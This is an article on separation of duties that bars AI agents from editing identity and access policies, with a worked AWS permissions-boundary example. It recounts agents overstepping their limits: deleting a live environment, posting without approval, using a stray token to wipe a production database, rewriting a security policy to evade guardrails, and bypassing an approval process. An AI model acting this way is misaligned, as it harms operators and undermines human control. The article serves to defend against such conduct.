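# Separation of duties that bars AI agents from changing identity and access policies

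## The rule and the identity systems it governs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, using its own credentials or someone else's. Some organisations let agents run their computer infrastructure but forbid them to change who may do what on it. This rule is a form of separation of duties, which divides a sensitive operation so that no single party can both propose and authorise it.

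An AI agent that maintains an online shop at night might restart hung servers and deploy new code. A mistake in either job can take the shop offline, but the agent can do other kinds of harm if it can also edit the policies that decide who has access to what. Suppose a deployment fails one night because the agent has no right to read the customer database. If the agent grants itself that right to complete the deployment, an unattended program can now read customer records without anyone having decided that it should. Another night, an engineer keeps reversing the agent's changes. The agent concludes that the engineer's account is causing the fault and removes its access, so the person best placed to stop the agent can no longer log in. Both failures can happen without an attacker or a malicious model. The same policies also set every other limit on the agent, so the right to edit them gives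 it more power than all its other rights combined.

### Principals, roles and policies

Identity and access management (IAM) is the set of systems and rules that determine what each person or program may do. A principal is any person, program or role that can make a request to a system. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder called it "the unit of accountability". If an agent works under an engineer's credentials, the system cannot distinguish it from the engineer. The logs will carry the engineer's name, and any limit on the agent will also limit the engineer.

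A role is a named set of rights that a principal can hold or take on. An engineer may work all day with ordinary rights and take on a database administrator's role for ten minutes to repair a table. Roles save administrators from listing every right for every person. They also mean that a principal's own entry may not show everything it can do, which also depends on the roles it can take on and the further roles those make available.

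A policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies certain actions on certain resources. In a well-designed system, a principal starts with no permissions and can do only what some statement allows, a design that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended and called fail-safe defaults. An explicit deny is a statement that forbids an action even if other statements allow it, as on Amazon Web Services. The difference between an explicit deny and a missing allow matters for an agent because anyone who can write a new allow can grant the missing permission, whereas an explicit deny stays in force until somebody removes it.

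Effective permissions are what a principal can do once every policy that applies to it has been combined. Roughly:

effective permissions = (rights that some policy allows, within every cap) − (rights that some policy explicitly denies)

Suppose the shop agent's role allows it to deploy code, read logs and edit policies. A cap on the role, such as an Amazon permissions boundary or service control policy, leaves out policy edits, and an explicit deny covers the payment logs. The agent can then deploy code and read every log except the payment logs. An auditor who read only one of the three documents would be wrong about what the agent can do.

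### The rule, stated exactly

An agent may not give itself rights or take rights away from people. It breaks the first part of this rule through a self-grant, in which it obtains, directly or through other systems, rights that no person gave it. It breaks the second through a human lockout, in which people lose the access they need to run or stop their own systems. Lockout gets less attention, but it is an old concern. Saltzer and Schroeder listed "unauthorized denial of use" with theft and tampering as one of three kinds of security violation, and they observed that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user who never sees the information.

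Stated that way, the rule still leaves open how far ahead one has to look. A more exact version needs a little notation. Let a state s be a complete description of the system: every account, role, group and policy, and also every file or setting that some program later turns into policy. Let E(p, s) be the effective permissions of principal p in state s, and let s₀ be the state in which people hand the system to the agent. The rule holds if, in every state s that the agent can reach from s₀ by its own actions,

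- E(agent, s) ⊆ C, where C is a ceiling that people have set on the agent's rights;
- E(h, s) = E(h, s₀) for every person h on a list of named people.

The agent's effective permissions have to include whatever it can do under any identity open to it, such as a role it can take on or an account it has created. Its "own actions" include everything that other programs do automatically as a result, but not decisions by people. If an engineer approves a new right for the agent, that decision sets a new ceiling and a new starting state, and the rule applies from there. The rule therefore depends heavily on the approval being a real decision, since an engineer who clicks "yes" to every request satisfies the definition but defeats its purpose. The condition on people requires their rights to stay equal to what they were, so the agent may not enlarge anyone's rights either. An agent that could give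 a cooperative colleague more rights could use that colleague to get around whoever set the ceiling.

The definition does not mention editing policy, so an agent could satisfy it and still have a narrow right to edit, such as giving new test accounts read access to a test database. It could also be broken by an agent with no right to edit any policy, as a small example shows.

Suppose the shop agent keeps the on-call list, a plain document naming whoever answers alarms that week. Every night a separate job reads the list, gives administrator rights to everyone on it and revokes everyone else's. The agent has been answering the alarms, so it adds itself to the list and removes an engineer who hasn't.

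| Step | Who acts | What happens | Agent's rights afterwards | Engineer's rights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Corrects the on-call list | Within the ceiling | Unchanged |
| 2 | Nightly job | Copies the list into the access policy | Administrator | No administrator rights |
| 3 | Agent | Edits the access policy directly | Whatever it chooses | Whatever it chooses |

A check that looks only at the agent's next action allows all of this. At step 1 the agent edits a document it is supposed to edit, and nobody's rights change. At step 2 the agent does nothing, so there is no action to check. By step 3 the policy allows what the agent wants to do. A check over reachable states rejects the arrangement before step 1, because the agent can write the list and the job turns the list into rights. Checking one step at a time would be enough only if the check also covered the nightly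 job and every other program that changes access, and worked out everyone's effective permissions before allowing each change. In the most common real version of the example, infrastructure code replaces the list and a deployment pipeline replaces the job.

### How far anyone can check in advance

Early in the history of computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder showed why changing permissions complicates protection by asking, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the list of who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on upwards.

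A year later, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) put the question into mathematical form in *Protection in Operating Systems*. Their model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or a running program), a column for each object, and a set of rights in each cell. The table changes only through commands. A command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, performs a fixed series of basic operations, with no loops or further branches. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. The "safety" question is whether, from a given starting table, any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that did not hold it before.

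They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system and every starting table. The proof builds a protection system that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A chain of subjects represents the machine's tape, the rights each subject holds over itself represent the symbol written there, and each command carries out one move. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and it was already known that no algorithm can predict that for every machine. A separate algorithm for each system would not always work either, because the same construction yields one fixed set of commands for which no algorithm handles every starting table.

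*Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026), drawing on a security textbook by Bishop, describes the construction as deliberately artificial and its assumptions as impractical for real systems, while Harrison and his co-authors called the same assumptions surprisingly weak. Both descriptions have some truth. Organisations don't build Turing machines out of staff accounts, but the operations involved (creating a principal, giving it rights, testing for rights) are ordinary features of a cloud platform. The theorem rules out a single method for deciding safety in all systems. Harrison and his colleagues stressed that it leaves open the possibility of deciding safety in a particular system, which is all that an organisation needs.

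Restrictions make the question answerable. If each command performs a single basic operation, the shortest sequence of commands that leaks a right has a maximum length, roughly the number of kinds of right, times one more than the number of subjects, times one more than the number of objects. With 10 kinds of right and 50 objects, 20 of them subjects, that comes to about 10,700 commands, so a program can determine whether a leak is possible. Harrison and colleagues conceded that such systems are "not terribly realistic", since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. If commands cannot create anything, the table has only finitely many possible contents and the question is again decidable, though the work can become impractical as the table grows. Lipton and Snyder soon described a more restricted model in which the answer takes time proportional to the size of the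 system, as *The Design and Demonstration of an Actor-Based, Application-Aware Access Control Evaluation Framework* (2013) recounts.

For systems outside these classes, an analyst can still search for a leak. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes search methods that try promising sequences of commands first. If the search finds a leak, the system is unsafe, but if it finds none, the system may still be unsafe. Analysis by hand can also be wrong. According to *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025), Tripunitara and Li had to correct several errors in widely circulated proofs about the 1976 model.

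A defender can also settle for a test that errs on the side of caution. Harrison and colleagues compared this to programming languages, where a standard test certifies many grammars as unambiguous and leaves the status of the rest open. The equivalent for an agent would be to treat write access to anything a stronger identity acts on as if it gave the agent all of that identity's rights. This test will reject some harmless arrangements, but it will not pass a harmful one as long as the list of things that stronger identities act on is complete. Keeping the agent from creating new principals makes that list much easier to complete.

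The 1976 paper recommends removing "reliable" subjects from the table before testing, meaning those who could pass on a right but whom the owner trusts not to. Otherwise the answer is trivially "unsafe", because an administrator can always grant anything. For an agent, the test leaves out the human administrators but keeps the nightly job, which hands out rights without judging whether it should. Safety in this sense concerns only rights gained. The proof for single-operation systems even discards deletions, because losing a right never helps cause a leak in that model. A tool built on this definition can therefore miss a human lockout. No general procedure can decide whether a lockout is possible either, because the imitated machine's final state can be made to trigger the deletion of a person's right.

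### Separation of duties before AI agents

Organisations divided sensitive work long before anyone could analyse the practice formally. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) traces it to accounting and financial workflow. Saltzer and Schroeder brought a version of it into computing as "separation of privilege", the principle that a mechanism requiring two keys is more robust than one requiring a single key. They credited the observation to R. Needham in 1973. If different programs, organisations or people hold the keys, they wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" can compromise what the keys protect (reproduced in Shostack, *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*). For agents, accidents deserve as much weight as deception and breaches of trust.

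In a 1987 paper comparing commercial and military security policies, David Clark and David Wilson made separation of duties central to their model of commercial security. Military computer security had concentrated on keeping secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about keeping their records correct, and that they do this by letting staff alter data only through approved procedures and by splitting each transaction among several people. For example, one employee authorises a purchase, another records the delivery, and another approves the payment. Their model also restricts changes to the access rules. Only a person with authority to certify a procedure may change the list of who can run it, and that person may not run it. The ban on AI agents editing access policy closely resembles this rule, with the agent in place of the person who runs the procedure.

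Control catalogues then adopted the principle. The best known is Special Publication 800-53 from NIST, the US standards institute. Its account-management control requires designated people to approve requests for new accounts, and lists account types including individual accounts, emergency accounts and service accounts, which programs use. The separation-of-duties control, AC-5, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties it needs to separate, and to define access authorisations that support the separation. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists AC-5 for systems at the moderate and high levels, where a breach would do serious damage or worse.

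NIST's commentary on AC-5, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, adds two points that apply well to agents. The people who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions, so an agent that gained the power to change access should still be unable to alter the record of that change. An organisation also has to consider all of its systems together because violations can span them, as in the on-call example, where the document store and the access policy each looked sound on its own.

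A stricter control, AC-3(2), requires dual authorisation, also known as two-person control, in which two authorised individuals must approve certain commands, chosen by the organisation, before they are carried out. In a discussion reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and warns organisations to weigh the risk of requiring dual authorisation where an emergency needs an immediate response. On a plain reading of "individuals", an agent's approval does not count as either of the two.

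According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, separation of duties works among people because a person cannot approve their own request, but agents can in effect approve their own by routing requests through one another. Two agents under one operator's instructions, perhaps running the same model, may appear as separate approvers on an organisation chart but act as one.

### What the guidance of 2026 asks for

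Neither of the two main international texts of 2026 bars agents outright from making access changes. The stricter on this point is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand and published in May. One of its recommended practices is to "prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges" or from initiating unapproved delegation without expiry timers and a record of who granted what. As worded, the condition about timers and records could apply to both parts, which would let an agent change its own privileges if the change expired and was recorded. More likely, the condition applies only to delegation, and the ban on self-modification is absolute.

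Even so, the ban covers only an agent's own privileges. For changes to anyone else's, the agencies rely on general measures: least privilege (giving an agent only the rights its task needs), short-lived credentials for privileged actions, logs of every identity and privilege change, and human approval before any high-impact action. They want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Their examples of high-impact actions are system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records, so an organisation that wanted to include access policy changes would have to add them. The agencies do not discuss agents removing people's access.

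The agencies explicitly recommend separation of duties, with agents in distinct roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". They suggest approval by several agents for actions of moderate stakes, and human approval as well for high stakes. The suggestion for moderate stakes raises the problem of agents approving one another, so it is important that access changes count as high stakes. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which does not seem to describe the work of an agent with power over production servers.

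The other text is from Singapore's second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, also in May 2026, where researchers, developers and officials agreed on ten principles for managing agents. The principles list autonomous privilege escalation as a hazard and call for a stricter form of least privilege than the traditional one. An agent's rights should shrink and grow with its current task, and any escalation should need explicit authorisation. Developers should specify which actions are entirely outside an agent's scope, but the principles don't require them to include access changes. The text also cites stricter recommendations from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which tell deployers to keep agents from using administrator privileges at all. This would rule out most access changes as a side effect.

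The Singapore group's position on human lockout is closer to the rule than the six agencies' position, because of a principle the group calls interruptibility. Operators must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the controls they use. The group cites a recommendation from Singapore's media and technology regulator that the off switch run on separate infrastructure, out of the agent's reach. Such a switch protects only the operators' vital right to stop the agent. An engineer whose account the agent has deleted could still stop it if the switch does not depend on that account, but could not log in to repair what it had done.

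## Incidents in which agents used or changed access rights

Between December 2025 and April 2026, AI agents contributed to three widely reported failures, at Amazon, Meta and PocketOS, a small software company. The damage came through existing access rights, and no agent edited an access policy. The cases are therefore mostly useful for judging what a ban on editing policies would and would not prevent.

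### Kiro at Amazon, December 2025

Kiro is an AI coding agent that Amazon sells and also uses itself. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let Kiro change a live system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran, and the system was down for 13 hours. This account comes from a February 2026 Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter, which The Decoder summarised in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The system was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, and the outage affected one of the two AWS regions in mainland China.

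Little else about the task is public. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that in this outage and one other, engineers had let an agent "resolve an issue without intervention", but nobody has said what the issue was. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives the date only as approximately 15 December. Rebuilding from scratch is a normal way to repair a test copy of a system, where the wait doesn't matter, but when an agent rebuilds a live system, customers can't use it until the rebuild finishes.

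Engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such a change. The Financial Times reports that they didn't need it here, and that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator, with the same permissions. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) describes the normal rule as sign-off from two humans, which is probably the same arrangement (the engineer and one colleague) counted differently. Neither account explains why the rule didn't stop the change. The most likely explanation is that the engineer's role could alter the live system directly, bypassing the process that requires a second approval.

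Amazon published a rebuttal on 20 February 2026 and gave further statements to reporters. The two sides compare as follows.

| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and re-create the environment | User error, "specifically misconfigured access controls"; the involvement of AI was a coincidence |
| Permissions | Kiro had the same permissions as its operator | The engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected |
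| Approval | No second person had to approve the change | By default, Kiro asks its user for authorisation before it acts |
| Scale | A 13-hour interruption | A brief and "extremely limited" event in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |

In both accounts, the engineer had enough access for the change to go through, and neither suggests that Kiro gained a right the engineer lacked. They differ over what to call the cause. Amazon argues, correctly, that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have done the same damage with the same misconfigured role. But The Verge's writer doubted that an engineer would deliberately scrap and rebuild something to make a change, except in dire circumstances. The deletion happened because of the agent's judgement, and the role made it possible. Amazon's explanation is the more convenient one for a company that sells the agent, but it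 is also more useful to defenders, because an organisation can correct a role in advance far more reliably than an agent's judgement.

Amazon's point about default authorisation is weaker. Users configure which actions Kiro can take alone, and the engineer running the agent authorises the rest. Only one person is therefore involved, whereas the normal rule also required a colleague's approval.

Afterwards Amazon introduced "numerous safeguards", including staff training and mandatory peer review for production access (access to live systems). The Decoder thought these measures were hard to square with the claim of user error, but peer review is an ordinary remedy for user error, so they do little to settle the dispute. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers access by an agent. "Peer review for production access" could also mean that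 a colleague reviews each change or that a colleague reviews who gets access, and only the second would have caught the role itself. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, went further in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, saying that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production at all, with or without AI.

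The incident involved neither half of the rule. A person had assigned the role, though by mistake, so Kiro's use of it was not a self-grant, and nobody has reported that staff lost access. A ban on editing access policies would not have stopped Kiro from deleting the environment. In the notation of the exact rule, the agent's effective permissions were already outside the ceiling C in the starting state s₀, so an organisation that checks only for changes to access would miss the problem.

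The evidence is good on permissions, because Amazon volunteered the misconfigured role, but weaker on the agent's conduct. TechTarget noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion, so that claim rests on the accounts of unnamed employees. Amazon's statements about the other outage also shifted. The Financial Times linked that outage to another Amazon tool, Q Developer, and reported Amazon as saying that it had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon's rebuttal then called the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false". In GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, a spokesperson later explained that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. These statements can all be true, but it was not clear until the third that a second event had occurred.

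### Wrong advice at Meta, March 2026

At Meta, people gained access they should not have had, although the agent involved changed no settings. The Information first reported the incident in March 2026, based on internal messages and an incident report, and Meta confirmed that it happened.

An employee at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Only the engineer was supposed to see the answer, according to The Verge's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026). An employee then followed the advice, which was wrong. According to Futurism, engineers had access for almost two hours to large amounts of company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the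 second-highest level on its severity scale.

Meta's spokesperson put the responsibility on the employee who followed the advice. "The agent took no action aside from providing a response to a question," the spokesperson told The Verge, adding that a footer identified the author as a bot and that the employee's reply in the thread showed they knew this. But posting publicly without approval was also an action, so the claim is true only of technical changes. The spokesperson also argued that a human could have given the same bad advice, to which The Verge responded that a human might have tested it further before sharing it.

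A ban on agents changing access policies would not have prevented this incident. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro, for *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, that the agent needed no privileged access to cause a breach, only "a human to trust its output". The exact rule also excludes this case, because a person decided to act on the agent's advice. That exclusion would be hard to defend if the person had followed the instructions as mechanically as the nightly job copied the on-call list, because in both cases a more privileged identity grants access based on text written by a less privileged party.

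Neither half of the rule in its short form describes what went wrong, because the agent gained no rights and the employees gained access rather than being locked out. The outcome does resemble an agent enlarging other people's rights, which the exact version forbids. To prevent it, Meta would have had to limit what the employee could change alone. A second reviewer or an automatic check on who would gain access gives an organisation a chance to stop one person from exposing sensitive data to a whole group of engineers with a single change, wherever the idea came from. Keeping the agent from posting unprompted would have helped too, although the engineer might have passed on the same advice by hand.

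Amazon had a similar case in its retail business at about the same time. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the staff meeting to discuss them. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that an engineer in that case had followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. If Amazon's version is right, two large companies had outages or exposures within a few weeks because an employee with sufficient access rights followed an AI tool's advice.

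The order of events at Meta is well established, since a reporter saw the incident report and the company confirmed the core of it. The mechanism is less clear because nobody has said publicly what the employee changed. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* mentions that the internal report listed other, unspecified issues that led to the breach, and one of those may have contributed more to it than the advice did. Meta says that "no user data was mishandled", and a source said there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access.

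### PocketOS and the token on disk, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and hosted its database with the cloud provider Railway. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a private copy for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It searched unrelated files, found an API token (a string that lets a program act on an account without a password) and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database.

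Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes, in a passage quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, that nothing in Railway's process for creating tokens warned him that this one could also delete live data. Railway largely concedes the point. In the company's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but that this one covered everything in the account because "the path of least resistance" produced more access than the work required. Railway recovered the data. It also changed its API so that deleted volumes stay recoverable for 48 hours, as those deleted through its dashboard already did.

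Of the three main incidents, this one comes closest to a self-grant, because nobody gave the agent the token or the authority that came with it. The agent obtained both by looking for them. It edited no policy, so a ban worded as "agents may not change access policies" would not have covered the incident. The exact rule does, because a token in a readable file is an identity open to the agent. Crane's company did not implicitly give the agent the token by letting it read the disk, just as a person who leaves a key in a drawer has not decided that everyone in the building should use it.

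This incident has the strongest evidence of the three, because the customer and the host both published accounts and agree on the token, its scope and the deletion. They disagree mainly about how much Railway's design is to blame. Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That text is weaker evidence than the rest, because a model asked to explain its action produces a plausible explanation whether or not it describes the actual cause.

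### When an agent inherits a person's credentials

Kiro worked with its operator's permissions, and the PocketOS agent used a token that its operator had left on a computer. In each case, the request was valid and came from an identity with the right to make it, so the system carried it out. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API handled the agent's request as it would have handled one from an automated deployment script.

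Inheriting credentials is attractive because an engineer who starts an agent in their own session does not have to create an account for it or decide what access it needs. But people usually hold more rights than they use. An engineer may have been able to delete a live database for years without doing it, and the organisation has in effect been relying on the engineer's habits as a control. An agent with the same rights has different habits. Abdelwahab observes that a person knows "production" and "staging" mean different things even where an API treats them alike, but an agent often does not.

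Borrowed credentials also make logs incomplete. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala describes teams that let an assistant use a shared administrator account so that a demonstration will work. When the assistant later gives someone access to a dashboard, the log shows a legitimate grant by an administrator, but not who asked for the access or whether anyone approved it.

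Vuppala connects this to the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a trusted program to use its privileges for the wrong party. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) analyses one case. An agent could add a recovery email address to an account, but its code did not check that the person in the chat owned the account. Anyone who controls the recovery address can reset the password, so an attacker who persuaded the agent to add their address could take over the account. This would lock out a customer rather than the people running the system, and it would not change any access policy. The article's remedy is to take the requester's identity from the authenticated session, which the conversation cannot alter.

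The alternative to inheritance is to let an agent act on a person's behalf under its own name. AI Engineer (2026), summarising a conference talk, separates this from letting the agent act as that person. When the agent acts as user u, its effective permissions are simply E(u, s). When it acts on the user's behalf, they are roughly:

rights for this task = E(u, s) ∩ (rights the agent may ever hold) ∩ (rights the user agreed to for this task)

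Suppose an engineer can deploy code, read logs and delete volumes. The organisation lets the agent deploy code and read logs, but the engineer has asked it only to find out why a server is slow, so it can only read logs. If the engineer's role turns out to be broader than expected, as at Amazon, the agent doesn't get the extra rights, because the organisation hasn't granted them to the agent and the task doesn't need them.

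Parts of this already exist as extensions to OAuth, the standard that lets people authorize one program to use their account in another. Vuppala points to two. Token Exchange lets an agent act for a user while the system records both identities, and Rich Authorization Requests let a program ask for one action on one resource, such as viewing a single dashboard, instead of a broad permission. Vuppala cautions that the identifier OAuth gives a client program identifies a registration and does not distinguish one run of an agent from another. Two runs working for different people could therefore look alike in a log that records only the client.

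OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. This gives a way to measure what narrower authority achieves. The PocketOS agent had an account-wide token, so its maximum completed effect was the loss of every volume in the account. If it had been able to reach only a token for the staging environment, the maximum would have been the loss of some test data. Stack Overflow argues that systems should check authority for every action and resource, so that a token issued to summarise a customer's support tickets cannot be used to refund an order.

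A separate identity also lets the organisation set a fixed cap on an agent's permissions. But as PocketOS shows, an agent with a restricted account can still use a stronger credential if it finds one in a file it can read. Removing stray credentials from places the agent can reach therefore matters as much as restricting its account.

### Two reports of agents acting on access rules

Two other stories describe agents that targeted the access rules themselves. These stories are more directly relevant to the ban than the Amazon, Meta and PocketOS incidents, but the evidence for them is much weaker.

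George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, described the first incident at RSAC, a large security conference, in March 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026), an agent was given a company's security policy as input and soon rewrote it to "get around the guardrails". SiliconANGLE's reporter attended the conference but does not name the session. It was probably Kurtz's main-stage keynote, since Conference Intel's *The Crash Test is Over* (2026), an AI-written review of that talk, mentions vivid anecdotes he had heard from customers. The account is therefore third-hand, the customer is anonymous, and Kurtz's company sells protection against such agents.

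If software enforced the policy, this was a clear case of an agent granting itself access, and a ban on policy changes would cover it. But a "security policy" can also be a written document for staff. Rewriting such a document would have gained the agent nothing unless a program, or the agent itself, took the agent's limits from the text. Without knowing which kind of policy it was, a defender cannot tell whether the company's access controls failed or whether the company had none and relied on the agent to obey a file it could edit.

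Vuppala gives a first-hand account of testing a workplace assistant that was supposed to file access requests for someone else to decide. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, and without being told to, the agent skipped the request and tried the permission endpoint, which grants access directly. Vuppala attributes this to eagerness to solve the problem and does not describe it as an attack.

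The agent was trying to give access to someone else, so neither half of the short rule covers its attempt. The exact rule does, because it bars agents from enlarging anyone's rights. A ban that only stopped agents from raising their own privileges would have allowed the attempt. The evidence is one person's recollection of a test, with no named product or model and no logs. Vuppala writes that the agent "tried" the endpoint but does not say whether the attempt succeeded, which would have depended on whether the assistant's credentials allowed it to grant access.

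## Amazon Web Services: fixed limits on an agent's role

An agent's credentials determine whether its attempt to change access succeeds, so the most direct defence is a limit on their permissions that the agent cannot change. AWS provides several such limits. They suit agents because nobody can predict which permissions an agent will use. An engineer can read an ordinary program's code, list the calls it makes to AWS and grant only those, but an agent chooses its calls while it runs. In a blog post on agent security, AWS advises customers to assume that an agent may use every permission it has, and to consider both what the job needs and how much damage they could accept.

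### How AWS decides a request

A customer with many AWS accounts can join them into an organisation, which has one management account and any number of member accounts. Five main kinds of policy affect whether AWS allows a request:

- An identity-based policy belongs to a role or user and grants it rights.
- A resource-based policy belongs to a resource, such as a storage bucket, and grants rights over it to the principals it names.
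- A permissions boundary caps one role or user.
- A session policy caps one session, meaning a single period for which somebody takes on a role.
- A service control policy (SCP) caps every principal in the member accounts it covers.

Boundaries, session policies and SCPs never grant anything. If no resource-based policy is involved, the result is:

effective permissions = (identity-based policy ∩ permissions boundary ∩ session policy ∩ SCP) − explicit denies

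The formula leaves out any cap that nobody has set. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user, Shirley, whose boundary allows only storage, monitoring and virtual servers, and whose identity-based policy allows only the creation of new users. No action is on both lists, so Shirley can do nothing, even though each document seems to allow her something.

AWS (2025) describes the order of the checks. AWS first searches every applicable policy for an explicit deny and refuses the request if it finds one. It then checks the organisation's caps, which are the SCPs and a similar kind of policy that protects resources. Next it checks resource-based policies, identity-based policies, the boundary and finally the session policy. If a cap is in place but has no statement allowing the action, AWS refuses the request, which it calls an implicit deny.

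Resource-based policies complicate this because an allow in one of them can settle the request before AWS consults the boundary or the session policy. Whether it does depends on whom the policy names. Where the principal and the resource are in the same account, the rules are:

| Who receives access from the resource-based policy | Can a boundary block it by leaving the action out? | Can a boundary block it with an explicit deny? |
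|---|---|---|
| A role | Yes | Yes |
| One session of a role | No | Yes |
| A user | No | Yes |
| Everyone, with a condition that narrows this to one role | No | Yes |

AWS evaluates SCPs earlier, so they apply in all four cases. AWS also treats two kinds of resource-based policy more strictly. A role's trust policy, which lists who may assume the role, and an encryption key's policy must themselves allow access, whatever the principal's own policies grant.

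The AWS guide to boundaries shows why it matters whether a boundary denies access or just doesn't mention it. In its example, a user named Nikhil has a boundary that explicitly denies access to a bucket of logs and does not mention AWS's store for passwords and other secrets. He can't open the bucket even if somebody adds him to the bucket's policy, but he can read a secret if somebody adds him to that secret's policy.

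AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends a permissions boundary on every agent role, as a ceiling that holds even if somebody modifies the agent's policies. This is true for identity-based policies, but a resource-based policy can allow an action that the boundary merely omits. The boundary should therefore explicitly deny whatever the agent must never touch. The agent should also have no right to write resource-based policies, because it could use them to grant itself access.

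### A worked example

Suppose the shop agent deploys small applications on Lambda, an AWS service that runs code without the customer managing a server. New applications sometimes need new roles, so the agent may create roles, but only if they carry the same boundary as its own. These are the key statements of that boundary, named AgentBoundary:

```json
[
  { "Sid": "Deploy", "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": ["lambda:CreateFunction", "lambda:UpdateFunctionCode"],
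    "Resource": "arn:aws:lambda:eu-west-1:111122223333:function:shop-*" },

  { "Sid": "CreateOnlyCappedRoles", "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": ["iam:CreateRole", "iam:AttachRolePolicy",
               "iam:PutRolePermissionsBoundary"],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/app/*",
    "Condition": { "StringEquals": { "iam:PermissionsBoundary":
      "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/AgentBoundary" } } },

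  { "Sid": "AssignAppRoles", "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "iam:PassRole",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/app/*" },

  { "Sid": "NoBoundaryEdits", "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": ["iam:CreatePolicyVersion", "iam:SetDefaultPolicyVersion",
               "iam:DeletePolicyVersion", "iam:DeletePolicy"],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/AgentBoundary" },

  { "Sid": "NoBoundaryRemoval", "Effect": "Deny",
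    "Action": "iam:DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary",
    "Resource": "*" },

  { "Sid": "LeavePeopleAlone", "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "iam:*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": { "StringEquals": {
      "aws:ResourceTag/PrincipalType": "Human" } } },

  { "Sid": "NoCustomerData", "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "dynamodb:*",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-west-1:111122223333:table/customers" }
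]
```

The agent's own role is outside the `role/app/` group. For a harder test, suppose the role has a careless identity-based policy that allows every Lambda, database and IAM action. The organisation's SCP allows everything and there is no session policy, so only the boundary limits the role. Four requests would then have the following results.

| The agent tries to | Identity-based policy | Boundary | Result |
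|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the code of the application `shop-basket` | Allows it | *Deploy* allows it | AWS carries it out |
| Attach a policy to its own role that allows reading the customer table | Allows it | No statement allows changes to a role outside `role/app/` | Implicit deny |
| Create the role `app/reports` without a boundary | Allows it | *CreateOnlyCappedRoles* does not match, because its condition fails | Implicit deny |
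| Detach the policy that gives an on-call engineer access, from a role tagged as human | Allows it | *LeavePeopleAlone* forbids it | Explicit deny |

*NoCustomerData* would block every attempt to read the table even if the self-grant succeeded or an administrator attached the same policy by mistake.

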